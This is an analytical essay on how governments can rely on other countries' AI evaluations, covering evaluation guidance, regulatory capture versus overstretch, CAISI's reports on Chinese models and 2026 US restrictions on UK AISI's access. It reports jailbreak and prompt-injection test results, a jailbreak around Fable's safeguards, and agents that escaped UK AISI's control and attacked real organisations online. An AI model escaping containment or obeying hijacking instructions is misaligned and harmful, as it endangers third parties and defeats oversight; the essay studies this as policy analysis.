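The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science put many of these lessons into its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). The document makes non-binding recommendations, mainly for third-party evaluators.

The Network distinguishes between scoring a model's answers and producing them. Evaluators should always score answers with the same criteria and graders. They may use different prompts and settings for different models when measuring the most each can do, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Under this approach, the American and British reading scores could both be valid, as long as each institute explained what it was trying to measure.

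Evaluators who refine their prompts can end up fitting them to the particular questions in the test. To prevent this, the Network recommends that evaluators explore with a handful of questions, refine their methods on roughly 70–80%, and reserve the remaining 20–30% for the final score. This makes the result fairer but less precise. If a 100-question benchmark leaves 25 questions for the final score, a score of 50% would have a standard error of ten percentage points. The Network acknowledges that the right split depends on the number of questions.

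A relying authority would benefit most from the advice on keeping records. Evaluators should record:

- the exact version of the model, and which company's computers it ran on;
- the settings that affect its output, including temperature and how much reasoning it did;
- how many attempts it had at each question;
- whether its safeguards were on or off;
- the version of the test code;
- the settings they tried and rejected, with their reasons.

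They should also keep full logs of the model's answers and of any AI judge's decisions, and compare a sample of those decisions with human ones. Records like these would give an outsider a good chance of finding the mistake in Singapore's maths test.

One of the Network's recommendations could make results less independent. Companies that host a model sometimes run a degraded version of it, so the Network suggests checking early results against published scores, including the developer's own, and investigating large differences. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty set-up, but an evaluator who looks for bugs only when its score differs from the developer's will tend to get a score close to the developer's. A foreign government may then count the two scores as independent evidence.

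The Network's document covers only part of what governments want to know. It leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, studies of how much a model helps its users, and the interpretation of results. AISI reports that the members plan to work on agents next. A relying authority would also need to find out whether an institute had followed the advice, which again requires auditing.

### Who ran the models

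The joint exercises gave some institutes much more practice than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* coded the role each institute played in the three exercises. This gave 29 roles, with ten institutes in each of the first two exercises and nine in the last, which the United States did not join. Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it.

| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models |
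|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for some institutes may be too low. The report on the pilot names only the three institutes that led it, so the other seven have no recorded role, though some may have done useful work. Canada and Kenya may also have run models without recording it, or chosen to focus on other work. Canada's position suggests that national wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern.

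Kenya took on more work between exercises. In February 2025 it reviewed answers in Kiswahili, and by July it was also writing ten tasks of its own on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran these tasks on its own platform and set the scoring method. The AI judges disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kiswahili was among the languages where scoring was weakest. Kenya knew the language well but had little power to fix the scoring. The researchers don't claim that the division of work caused the problem. They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

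Kenya's experience is a warning for governments that plan to rely on joint tests, because an institute can be listed as a co-author on a joint report without being able to reproduce any of its results.

### Relying on a test you cannot repeat

An institute that can't run a model can't find out whether a better prompt or more attempts would have raised the score, but it can still check a good deal by reading code and logs. The three institutes in the pilot found the fault in the maths test this way, and evaluators in the July exercise found the wrong file name this way too. Canadian and Kenyan staff helped analyse the cyber records from that exercise even though neither institute has a documented run.

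Canada also produced one of the most useful insights of the July exercise without any recorded runs of its own. The smaller model seemed better at resisting hidden malicious instructions in Farsi than in English, and running the test again would only have produced the same score. The Canadian reviewers read what the agents had done and concluded that the models were probably just worse at following instructions in Farsi. They expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

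This kind of checking depends on the lead authority sharing its records. An institute that gets the logs can examine the evidence and reach its own view, but one that gets only a score, with no audit or long track record to go on, is deferring to the lead authority.

If the records are too sensitive to share, a relying institute could ask to send one of its staff to read them on the lead authority's premises. It could also write some test questions, as Kenya did, and keep them secret until the lead authority runs them. It would still have to trust the lead authority to run them properly, but neither the developer nor the lead authority could have prepared for them. Or it could ask another institute with access to the model to repeat the most important part of the testing.

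An institute with few staff has to decide which findings are worth this effort. AISI reports that France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision they need to inform and ask which results would change it. For an institute that can't run the model, reassuring findings usually deserve more of that effort than alarming ones, because failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than passing is that it has one.

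## When the lead authority is captured or overstretched

A relying authority that can check only a few findings has to guess which ones are likely to be wrong. It can guess better if it knows whether the lead authority is overstretched or captured. An overstretched authority lacks the staff, skills, time or access to support its findings. A captured authority has the means to do the work, but its findings favour the industry or government it serves. For example, an overstretched authority might fail to notice that a model can write working malware, while a captured one might notice but call it a minor concern or not publish the result.

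Capture and overstretch need different remedies. Suppose an institute with ten testers clears a dangerous model. If the testers ran out of time, hiring ten more might prevent the next mistake. If a minister told them to leave out the worst result, hiring more wouldn't help, because the minister could give the same order to a larger staff.

An overstretched authority can become captured because it depends on the company for information or access. An authority with too few engineers has to ask the company how the product works, and may come to see the product as the company does, which is roughly what happened between the FAA and Boeing. An institute that can test models only by invitation has a reason to avoid findings that might end the invitations, even if nobody threatens it. Araujo and colleagues noted criticism that the first institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive,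 might affect their impartiality. More money helps, because an institute with its own experts needs less from the company, but a legal right of access would help more.

Some authorities also have a duty to promote the industry they examine, so a damaging finding counts against their own success. The usual remedy is to give the two jobs to different bodies.

The home government can also put pressure on the lead regulator, and it doesn't always favour industry. A government may want lenient findings about a company that employs many of its voters, but harsh ones about a foreign rival or a domestic firm it has fallen out with. The law has to protect the regulator against this, for example by giving its director a fixed term or requiring it to publish its findings.

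### Diesel cars and the choice of authority

European car approval gave carmakers unusual influence because they could choose the lead authority. Before a reform in 2018, a carmaker could take a new model to the approval authority of any EU country, and once that authority approved it, the other member states had to allow its sale. Carmakers also paid the laboratories that did much of the testing. A strict authority risked losing business to a more lenient one abroad, and it could not protect its own citizens' air because cars approved in other countries would still drive on its roads.

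In September 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. About 8.5 million of these cars were in Europe, where national authorities had approved them.

The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry that December. The committee found that most diesel cars' emissions on the road differed greatly from their emissions in approval tests (European Parliament, 2017). The problem therefore went well beyond Volkswagen. The Commission and member states had known about it for more than a decade, according to *Clean up act on car emissions, MEPs tell EU* (EUbusiness, 2017). The environmental group Bellona (2017) reported that the committee also found member states had not reacted to clues of fraud. Gerben-Jan Gerbrandy, one of the two members who drafted the report, blamed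 "undue delays in decision-making, negligence and maladministration" (EUbusiness, 2017).

Gerbrandy described officials who failed to act, which doesn't establish that carmakers had corrupted anyone. Overstretch is a weak explanation for ten years of inaction on a known problem, particularly in countries with large car industries and plenty of engineers, though some of the smaller authorities may have lacked the equipment to test cars on the road. The system gave every national authority a reason not to investigate, and this can produce captured findings even if no official is dishonest.

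A dispute over Fiat shows how little a relying authority could do about it. In 2016 the German transport ministry reported that some Fiat models appeared to reduce their exhaust cleaning after about 22 minutes, when the official test lasted about 20. Italy had approved the cars and maintained that they were legal. Germany had the skill to find the suspected fault and a strong interest in fixing it, but it had to ask the Commission to mediate. (Germany was also less eager to pursue its own carmakers, and the Commission opened legal proceedings against both countries.)

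In April 2017, the European Parliament recommended more independent testing and stronger EU oversight. It wanted road tests to cover a wide range of temperatures, speeds, altitudes and engine loads, which would make the tests harder for a car to detect.

The EU adopted a new approval regulation in 2018, which has applied since September 2020. Carmakers can still choose their authority, and its approval is still valid throughout the EU. But the Commission can now audit the national authorities, test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. National authorities must test a minimum number of cars already on the market. A country that finds a dangerous or non-compliant car can restrict it on its own territory without waiting for the authority that approved it, the power Germany lacked in the Fiat dispute. The regulation did not create the separate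 EU agency that the inquiry committee wanted.

These changes address capture mainly by giving other authorities the means to act, which a larger budget for the Italian authority would not have done.

### Ireland's fines for technology companies

EU data protection law also has lead authorities, but it lets the other authorities overrule them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads any investigation that affects several countries. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok have their main European base in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for much of the world's consumer technology.

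When the DPC finishes an investigation, it sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection. If the DPC doesn't accept an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together all the national authorities. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it can't reach two-thirds in time. The DPC must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

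The Board's rulings led to much larger fines in three well-known cases:

| Case | Final decision | Fine the DPC proposed | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp: what it told people about its use of their data | September 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook: legal basis for personalised advertising | January 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook: transfers of personal data to the United States | May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

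In the WhatsApp case, eight authorities objected, and the final fine was at least four and a half times what the DPC had proposed. In the advertising case, the DPC's draft accepted that Facebook could rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for personalised advertising, and the Board rejected this. In the transfers case, the DPC proposed ordering Meta, Facebook's owner, to suspend the transfers but considered a fine unnecessary. Four authorities disagreed, and the Board sided with them.

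Critics of the DPC point out that Ireland depends heavily on these companies for jobs and corporation tax. In May 2021, the European Parliament called on the Commission to start legal proceedings against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly. That December, Justice Commissioner Didier Reynders replied to a group of MEPs that the Commission had no evidence that Ireland had broken the rules and that proceedings would be premature.

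There is good evidence that the DPC was overstretched. It had about 30 staff in 2014, four years before it took on its new role, and nearly 200 by the end of 2022. The companies it investigated could afford more lawyers than the DPC had staff. The staff shortage explains much of the delay that complainants objected to, and perhaps some gaps in the investigations.

A shortage of staff doesn't explain the proposed fines very well. By the time the DPC proposed €30–50 million for WhatsApp, it had finished investigating, and proposing €225 million would have taken hardly any more work. The disagreements over Facebook also came after the DPC had grown to several times its earlier size, so having more staff had not led it to interpret the law as the other regulators did.

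A lenient regulator may be cautious rather than captured. The GDPR had applied only since 2018, so there were few court rulings on how to calculate large fines, and the DPC would have to defend its decisions in court against well-funded companies. In the transfers case, most authorities didn't object to its draft. The DPC has since imposed large fines with less resistance, including a €310 million fine for LinkedIn in October 2024 that drew no objections from the other authorities. This could mean the DPC was never captured, or that repeated defeats at the Board changed its habits.

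The other authorities did not have to settle this, because they could argue that a fine was too low without proving why the DPC had proposed it. That is the main advantage of a right to object. But the right works best when the lead authority has produced a draft. If an investigation never starts, or leaves out the important issue, the others have much less to object to. In the 2023 Facebook advertising case, the Board tried to deal with this by telling the DPC to investigate further. The DPC challenged the instruction in court, arguing that the Board had no such power, but the EU's General Court ruled against the DPC in January 2025.

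The EU adopted a further procedural reform in November 2025, which will apply from April 2027. Lead authorities will generally have 15 months to investigate and send out a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. These deadlines should reduce delay, but they could make overstretch worse if governments don't provide more staff. Lead authorities will also have to send the relying authorities an early summary of the main issues, so that they can object to the scope of an investigation before the lead authority has spent a year on it.

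No such procedure exists for AI evaluations. If CAISI plays down a result, a foreign institute can disagree in public or in private, but it has no board to appeal to.

### CAISI's two jobs

CAISI is exposed to all three routes to capture. It tests unreleased American models through voluntary agreements, so it depends on the companies for access. In May 2026 it described itself as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government for testing, research and best practice on commercial AI. It is also part of the Commerce Department, whose mission is to promote economic growth. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that some lawmakers had discussed moving CAISI to another department partly for this reason.

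CAISI works with American AI companies and also evaluates their foreign competitors. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, publish the results, and assess the state of international competition. Even if CAISI's findings about foreign models are accurate, regulators elsewhere would still want to see the evidence behind them, because CAISI also works with those models' American competitors.

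CAISI's first large evaluation of this kind came out on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The main results appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*:

- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks.
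- One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model at a similar level of performance.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.
- When evaluators used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, and the American models answered 8%.
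- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the US government's report on Chinese AI models as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said it showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP repeated the word "adversary" in its own account, *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Hartford, a software developer, called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware.

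Hartford's criticism of the presentation is fair, but it doesn't refute the measurements. CAISI tested how easily the models could be hijacked, and a model can be easy to hijack without containing spyware. Lutnick's claim goes too far, because a test of three DeepSeek models can't show that foreign AI in general is dangerous. For a reader in Brazil or Kenya, foreign AI also includes American models.

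### Whether a third country could use the DeepSeek evaluation

Suppose Brazil is deciding whether government offices may use DeepSeek. It could give most weight to the security results, because they concern a real danger and Brazil could check them independently using the model weights DeepSeek publishes. It would first need the full results, since a ratio of 12 to one means something different if the American rate is 5% than if it is 0.1%.

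It would also need to ask exactly what CAISI had compared. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally and did not use the company's own service. The results therefore show how the model would behave if Brazilian offices ran it themselves, but DeepSeek's online service might behave differently if the company has added filters. In a later report on another Chinese model, CAISI warned that tests through developers' own services could give different results, especially for safeguards.

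The cost figure is less useful. The cheaper American model was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The comparison was legitimate because the two models performed similarly, but it depended on one month's prices and products. It also has little to do with safety. In its summary, NIST said DeepSeek lagged in four areas. Three of them (performance, cost and adoption) mostly concern commercial competition, and only security concerns risk.

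An evaluation can be accurate on every question and still favour one country through its choice of questions. CAISI measured how often models repeated Chinese government narratives. Brazil might accept that count and still want its own test, because it might care equally about American narratives or about false claims about its own elections.

CAISI's later reports are better evidence that its testers can publish results their government might not welcome. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, but found it cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. DeepSeek's model also scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests.

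CAISI chose its benchmarks for that evaluation in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek's own figures put the model only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate differed largely because it used different benchmarks, including tests that weren't public.

Even so, a foreign government should be careful with the figure of eight months. CAISI used a statistical method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

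probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

To combine the results, CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's model scored 96–97% in mathematics, close to the best American model. In cyber it scored 32%, which CAISI estimated from a subset of the tasks, while the best American model scored 71%. A government worried about cyberattacks should therefore look at the cyber results, because the average makes DeepSeek's model look closer to the frontier than it is in that field. Equal weights are reasonable, but other weights would change the estimated gap in months.

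CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did more to bring out a Chinese model's strengths. The testers used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, and noted that scores were 5–10% lower without it. They found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with published weights at its release, and that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks they tried worked on it. Its safeguards were weaker in other respects. It never refused on ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

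CAISI would be unlikely to have published this if it only wanted to discredit Chinese models. The political pressure on it seems to have affected the presentation of the 2025 evaluation, and which results became public, more than the scores.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

The US government was slow to publish its first DeepSeek results. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leadership couldn't decide what to do with them. The testers evidently had enough time to do their work, so more staff would not have shortened the delay.

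In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration carried out its new executive order on AI. This account comes from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models for the government. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible and praised its earlier work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

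The halt was not complete. CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July (NIST, 2026). That month, it also published a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed.

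Both exceptions concerned Chinese models. In August, a Democratic congressman complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI no longer published results on how Chinese models manipulate their answers (Khanna, 2026). By November, AP was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI has defensible reasons to publish more about Chinese models than American ones. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, while a report on an unreleased American model might reveal trade secrets or help attackers learn what the model can do. But this leaves a relying authority with the most information about models it could test itself, and the least about the closed American models for which it most needs CAISI's help.

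Several events point to political pressure on CAISI's staff as well. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributed his removal to his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. When the plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House emerged in October, a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters. Former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had already been asked to report informally to a White House office.

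Critics quoted by AP worry that the government could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others told AP that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, which would leave CAISI less overstretched but more exposed to capture. A foreign government that looked only at CAISI's budget would then think it had become more reliable.

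Industry support for an examiner is hard to interpret. OpenAI has asked the government to give CAISI more money and responsibility. A company may want a stronger examiner because it expects a friendly one, but it may also prefer experienced civilian testers to security agencies that could delay its releases. OpenAI's support doesn't show that CAISI is captured, but it is a good reason to look at any findings CAISI publishes on OpenAI's models.

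### Money, staff and goodwill

CAISI also has too little money for its job. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of the $10 million that Congress provides each year and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Together with AP's comparison of the two regular budgets, this implies that UK AISI has roughly $80–90 million a year. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted about a dozen staff and $10 million in funding at the American institute, so its regular budget has not grown, while the models and its list of duties have.

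The numbers of evaluations are closer. CAISI had completed more than 40 by May 2026, some of them on models not yet released. UK AISI said in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models. These totals aren't directly comparable, because one model can go through several evaluations, and one evaluation can take a day while another takes two months, so they don't show that CAISI gets more done with fewer resources.

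Transformer noted that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, but none from CAISI. That could be a sign that CAISI is overstretched. But CAISI may have reported its discoveries privately, or concentrated on what the models could do and left the safeguards to others. A foreign government can't tell from the companies' documents which explanation is right.

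The House bill that would write CAISI into law would also raise its funding to $20 million a year. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million, more than UK AISI has now. The larger sum would do more to relieve overstretch, but legal protection matters more against capture, because the White House would find it harder to sideline a body whose duties Congress had set. Even with both, officials could still withhold a report unless the law also required publication.

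UK AISI is in nearly the opposite position. It has money and a strong reputation, but its access depends on developers' goodwill, and its budget can't buy access if they withdraw it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says this goodwill is no longer certain after the institute lost access for 17 days at the White House's request.

There is little public evidence that dependence has softened UK AISI's findings. The vulnerabilities reported in the companies' own documents suggest that it does report problems and that developers give it access again afterwards. But developers chose what went into those documents. They might also welcome a list of faults they can fix before release but react differently to a public statement that a model is too dangerous to release, and UK AISI's independence has not yet been tested in that way.

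Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should do more than test unreleased models, such as helping British companies that check AI systems to win business. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. Their proposal also risks capture. The government hopes that Britain's AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. If UK AISI had to help that industry grow, it would have a reason to vouch for British testing firms, and foreign governments would have to treat its praise of those firms with more caution than its tests of American models.

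### Telling capture from overstretch

A relying authority will rarely be able to observe the lead authority's internal workings, so it has to look for patterns in the lead authority's findings, starting with the direction of the mistakes. Suppose later evidence corrects ten findings, nine of which had made a model look safer than it was. If mistakes were equally likely to go either way, nine or more of the ten would overstate safety only about 1% of the time.

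A lead institute that underestimates what a model can do may be captured, but it may also be overstretched, because testers who run out of time usually make the same mistake. Comparing the institute's mistakes across companies helps distinguish the two. If it underestimates domestic and foreign models by similar amounts, it probably needs more testers. If it underestimates domestic models and overestimates foreign ones, or is more lenient with companies its government favors, a relying authority should suspect capture.

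Other institutes can do only half of this comparison for CAISI. They can rerun its tests on Chinese models with published weights, where its government would probably prefer harsh findings. If the findings hold up, that shows CAISI is competent and fair to rivals, but not that it would be equally frank about an American model.

A relying authority can also learn from delays if it can find out where they happened. An overstretched institute takes a long time to finish its tests, or finishes them with few attempts and little elicitation. With DeepSeek-R1, the tests took a week and the decision to publish took months. A relying authority could routinely ask for the dates of the testing and of the decision to publish, along with a list of every evaluation the institute has completed, even if the list omits the results. If the institute has tested 40 models and published reports only on foreign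 ones, other governments will at least know which evaluations they haven't seen.

Staff changes also need careful interpretation. Unfilled posts and experts leaving for better salaries suggest that the authority is overstretched. The government's removal of a director after four days suggests political pressure, regardless of the authority's budget.

A relying authority should also compare the technical report with the announcement. An overstretched institute tends to produce a thin report, with missing settings, small samples or heavy use of the developer's data. When an institute is under political pressure, its report may be sound but officials may claim much more than it supports when they announce it, as with Lutnick's remarks about DeepSeek. In that case, the relying authority can still use the measurements if it gets the report and logs, not only the summary.

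The most direct way to tell whether a lead authority is captured or overstretched is to ask its testers a difficult question about one finding. Overstretched testers may answer that they didn't have time to try a longer attack, and may welcome another institute's offer to run it. If the testers have the answer but need a minister's permission to share it, extra testers from abroad won't help.

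## When the state of origin controls access to the model

EASA could have questioned Boeing more closely about the 737 MAX's flight controls in 2017, but it accepted the FAA's work. Reliance of this kind is chosen, because the authority could check a finding but decides not to, whereas reliance is forced when the authority can't check because someone has denied it access. In September 2026, UK AISI was forced to rely on others' findings for at least one American model because it had been denied access.

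Voluntary and forced reliance can look the same from outside, since the relying authority runs no tests either way. But when an authority could check and chooses not to, its choice is at least weak evidence that it trusts the lead authority, and it can change its mind, as EASA did in March 2019. Forced reliance is no evidence of trust, and it gives the lead authority less reason to be careful because no foreign examiner can catch its mistakes.

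A government without access to the model can disregard the lead authority's finding and decide without one, but its citizens may already be using the model by the time it decides. It may also have no finding to consider, because CAISI has largely stopped publishing its assessments. In that case, a foreign government can infer from a model's release only that the United States did not prevent it.

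If the US government forbade Boeing to send documents about an aircraft to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), EASA could refuse to validate the aircraft. The UK AI Security Institute could not respond in the same way if the US government blocked its access to a model, because it does not issue approvals that it could withhold.

### The export controls of June 2026

The United States had already restricted foreign access to AI models when it reportedly asked developers to keep them from British testers. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has safeguards for public use, while Mythos has fewer and goes only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the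 order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards to reach the abilities of Mythos. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that Amazon had found it. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said the government's letter gave no details of the concern, so a foreign authority had little evidence for judging the dispute.

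UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and a British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had also been given early access to Mythos (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Downing Street still failed to win an exemption for Britain. An unnamed source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The European Commission also objected, saying that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners.

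The Commerce Department first let selected American organisations use Mythos again, then lifted the controls for everyone on 30 June. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reported that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on security for future models, and that the department kept the right to bring back licensing. An unnamed source said Anthropic had also added a safeguard against the jailbreak. UK AISI had tested Fable before the launch, so its finding could not have covered the safeguard and was already out of date.

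The White House was also asking OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing one unnamed source, called this the first such request before a release. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. In August an administration official said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. That may be legally correct, but a company that has just had two products off the market for 18 days has good reason to comply with the next request.

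### The request to withhold models from UK AISI

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but only to American organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business and trade committee, that Anthropic had "made clear" that nobody outside the United States had access. He added that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Cabinet Office said the same in a statement quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Officially, then, UK AISI had access to only one of the two leading American models released that week.

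The official record contains no explanation. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both that official and Politico's American source were anonymous, but confirmation from two governments is fairly good evidence that the request was made.

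Some British officials suspected that the request was why UK AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1, but the Financial Times could not confirm this and Anthropic declined to comment, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Anthropic said in its announcement only that it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access.

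On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters' questions about this (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said on the record that UK AISI was testing the latest models. He named only Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether the models being tested included Mythos 5.1. He also spoke of working with the Americans to "retain" access. The Indian Express, carrying a Reuters report, noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

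Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the loss of access at 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but nobody has published the date of the request. UK AISI had gone at least 40 days without access to Mythos 5.1 when the Telegraph published its report, and it may not have received the model at all.

The British government makes such gaps hard to see. In January Narayan told Parliament that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). A third country that relies on UK AISI therefore can't tell whether the institute tested a model and found nothing worth reporting, chose not to test it, or never got access. The institute could remove much of this uncertainty by listing the models it asked for but did not receive.

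### The American and British cases for going first

The senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review models and secure US systems before partners got access. This is a reasonable aim. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, a government with early access can use it to find and repair flaws in its own networks before attackers have anything similar. Will Loucks of the Office of the National Cyber Director has said the number of known vulnerabilities rose sharply over the past two years, according to CyberScoop.

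Each additional tester also creates some risk. On 28 July, UK AISI discovered that AI agents had escaped its control during a cyber test. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. No source connects the incident with the American request, and American developers have had similar accidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The incident is a good reason to demand better security from every tester rather than to exclude only foreign ones.

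Britain has the same reason as the United States to want early access. If American agencies can repair their systems before a model's release and British agencies can't, Britain is more exposed when the model comes out. Two British government pilots used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Security specialists made a similar argument in an open letter against the June export controls, reported in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. They said the controls took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models with published weights were only months behind.

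With Mythos 5.1, Britain had a more specific reason to worry. Anthropic limited the model to American organisations on the same day that it put Fable 5.1 on general sale. AWS (2026) described the two as the same underlying model, with Mythos keeping its full cyber and biological capabilities. A British criminal could therefore buy access to Fable 5.1 and try to break its safeguards. UK AISI could test those safeguards as a customer, but it needed Mythos 5.1 to measure what the criminal would gain by breaking them. In June, the US government had blocked both earlier models because of the same danger.

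According to Mint, De Zoete wrote in his letter that UK AISI could still test a range of models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps". Tests of GPT-6 Astra would give the institute a rough idea of what Mythos 5.1 could do if the two had similar abilities. They would reveal much less about Anthropic's safeguards, because each company builds its own.

### When "first" means "only"

The reported request was for the United States to test models first, which need not stop Britain from testing them before release. The American official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That could be true even though UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, if the Americans had simply finished in time. But the length of the American review and the release date together determine how much time is left:

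British testing time before release = time from completion to release − length of the American review

Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before its planned release, and the American review comes first. If that review takes 20 days, UK AISI has ten days for its own. If it takes 30 days, the most that the June executive order asks for, UK AISI has no time left, and the American review is the only one before release unless the developer delays the release.

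Even a partial delay can make a finding less reliable. If a thorough British test takes 15 days and the institute has only 10, it will probably run the quick automated tests and cut back on elicitation, which may make the model look safer than it is.

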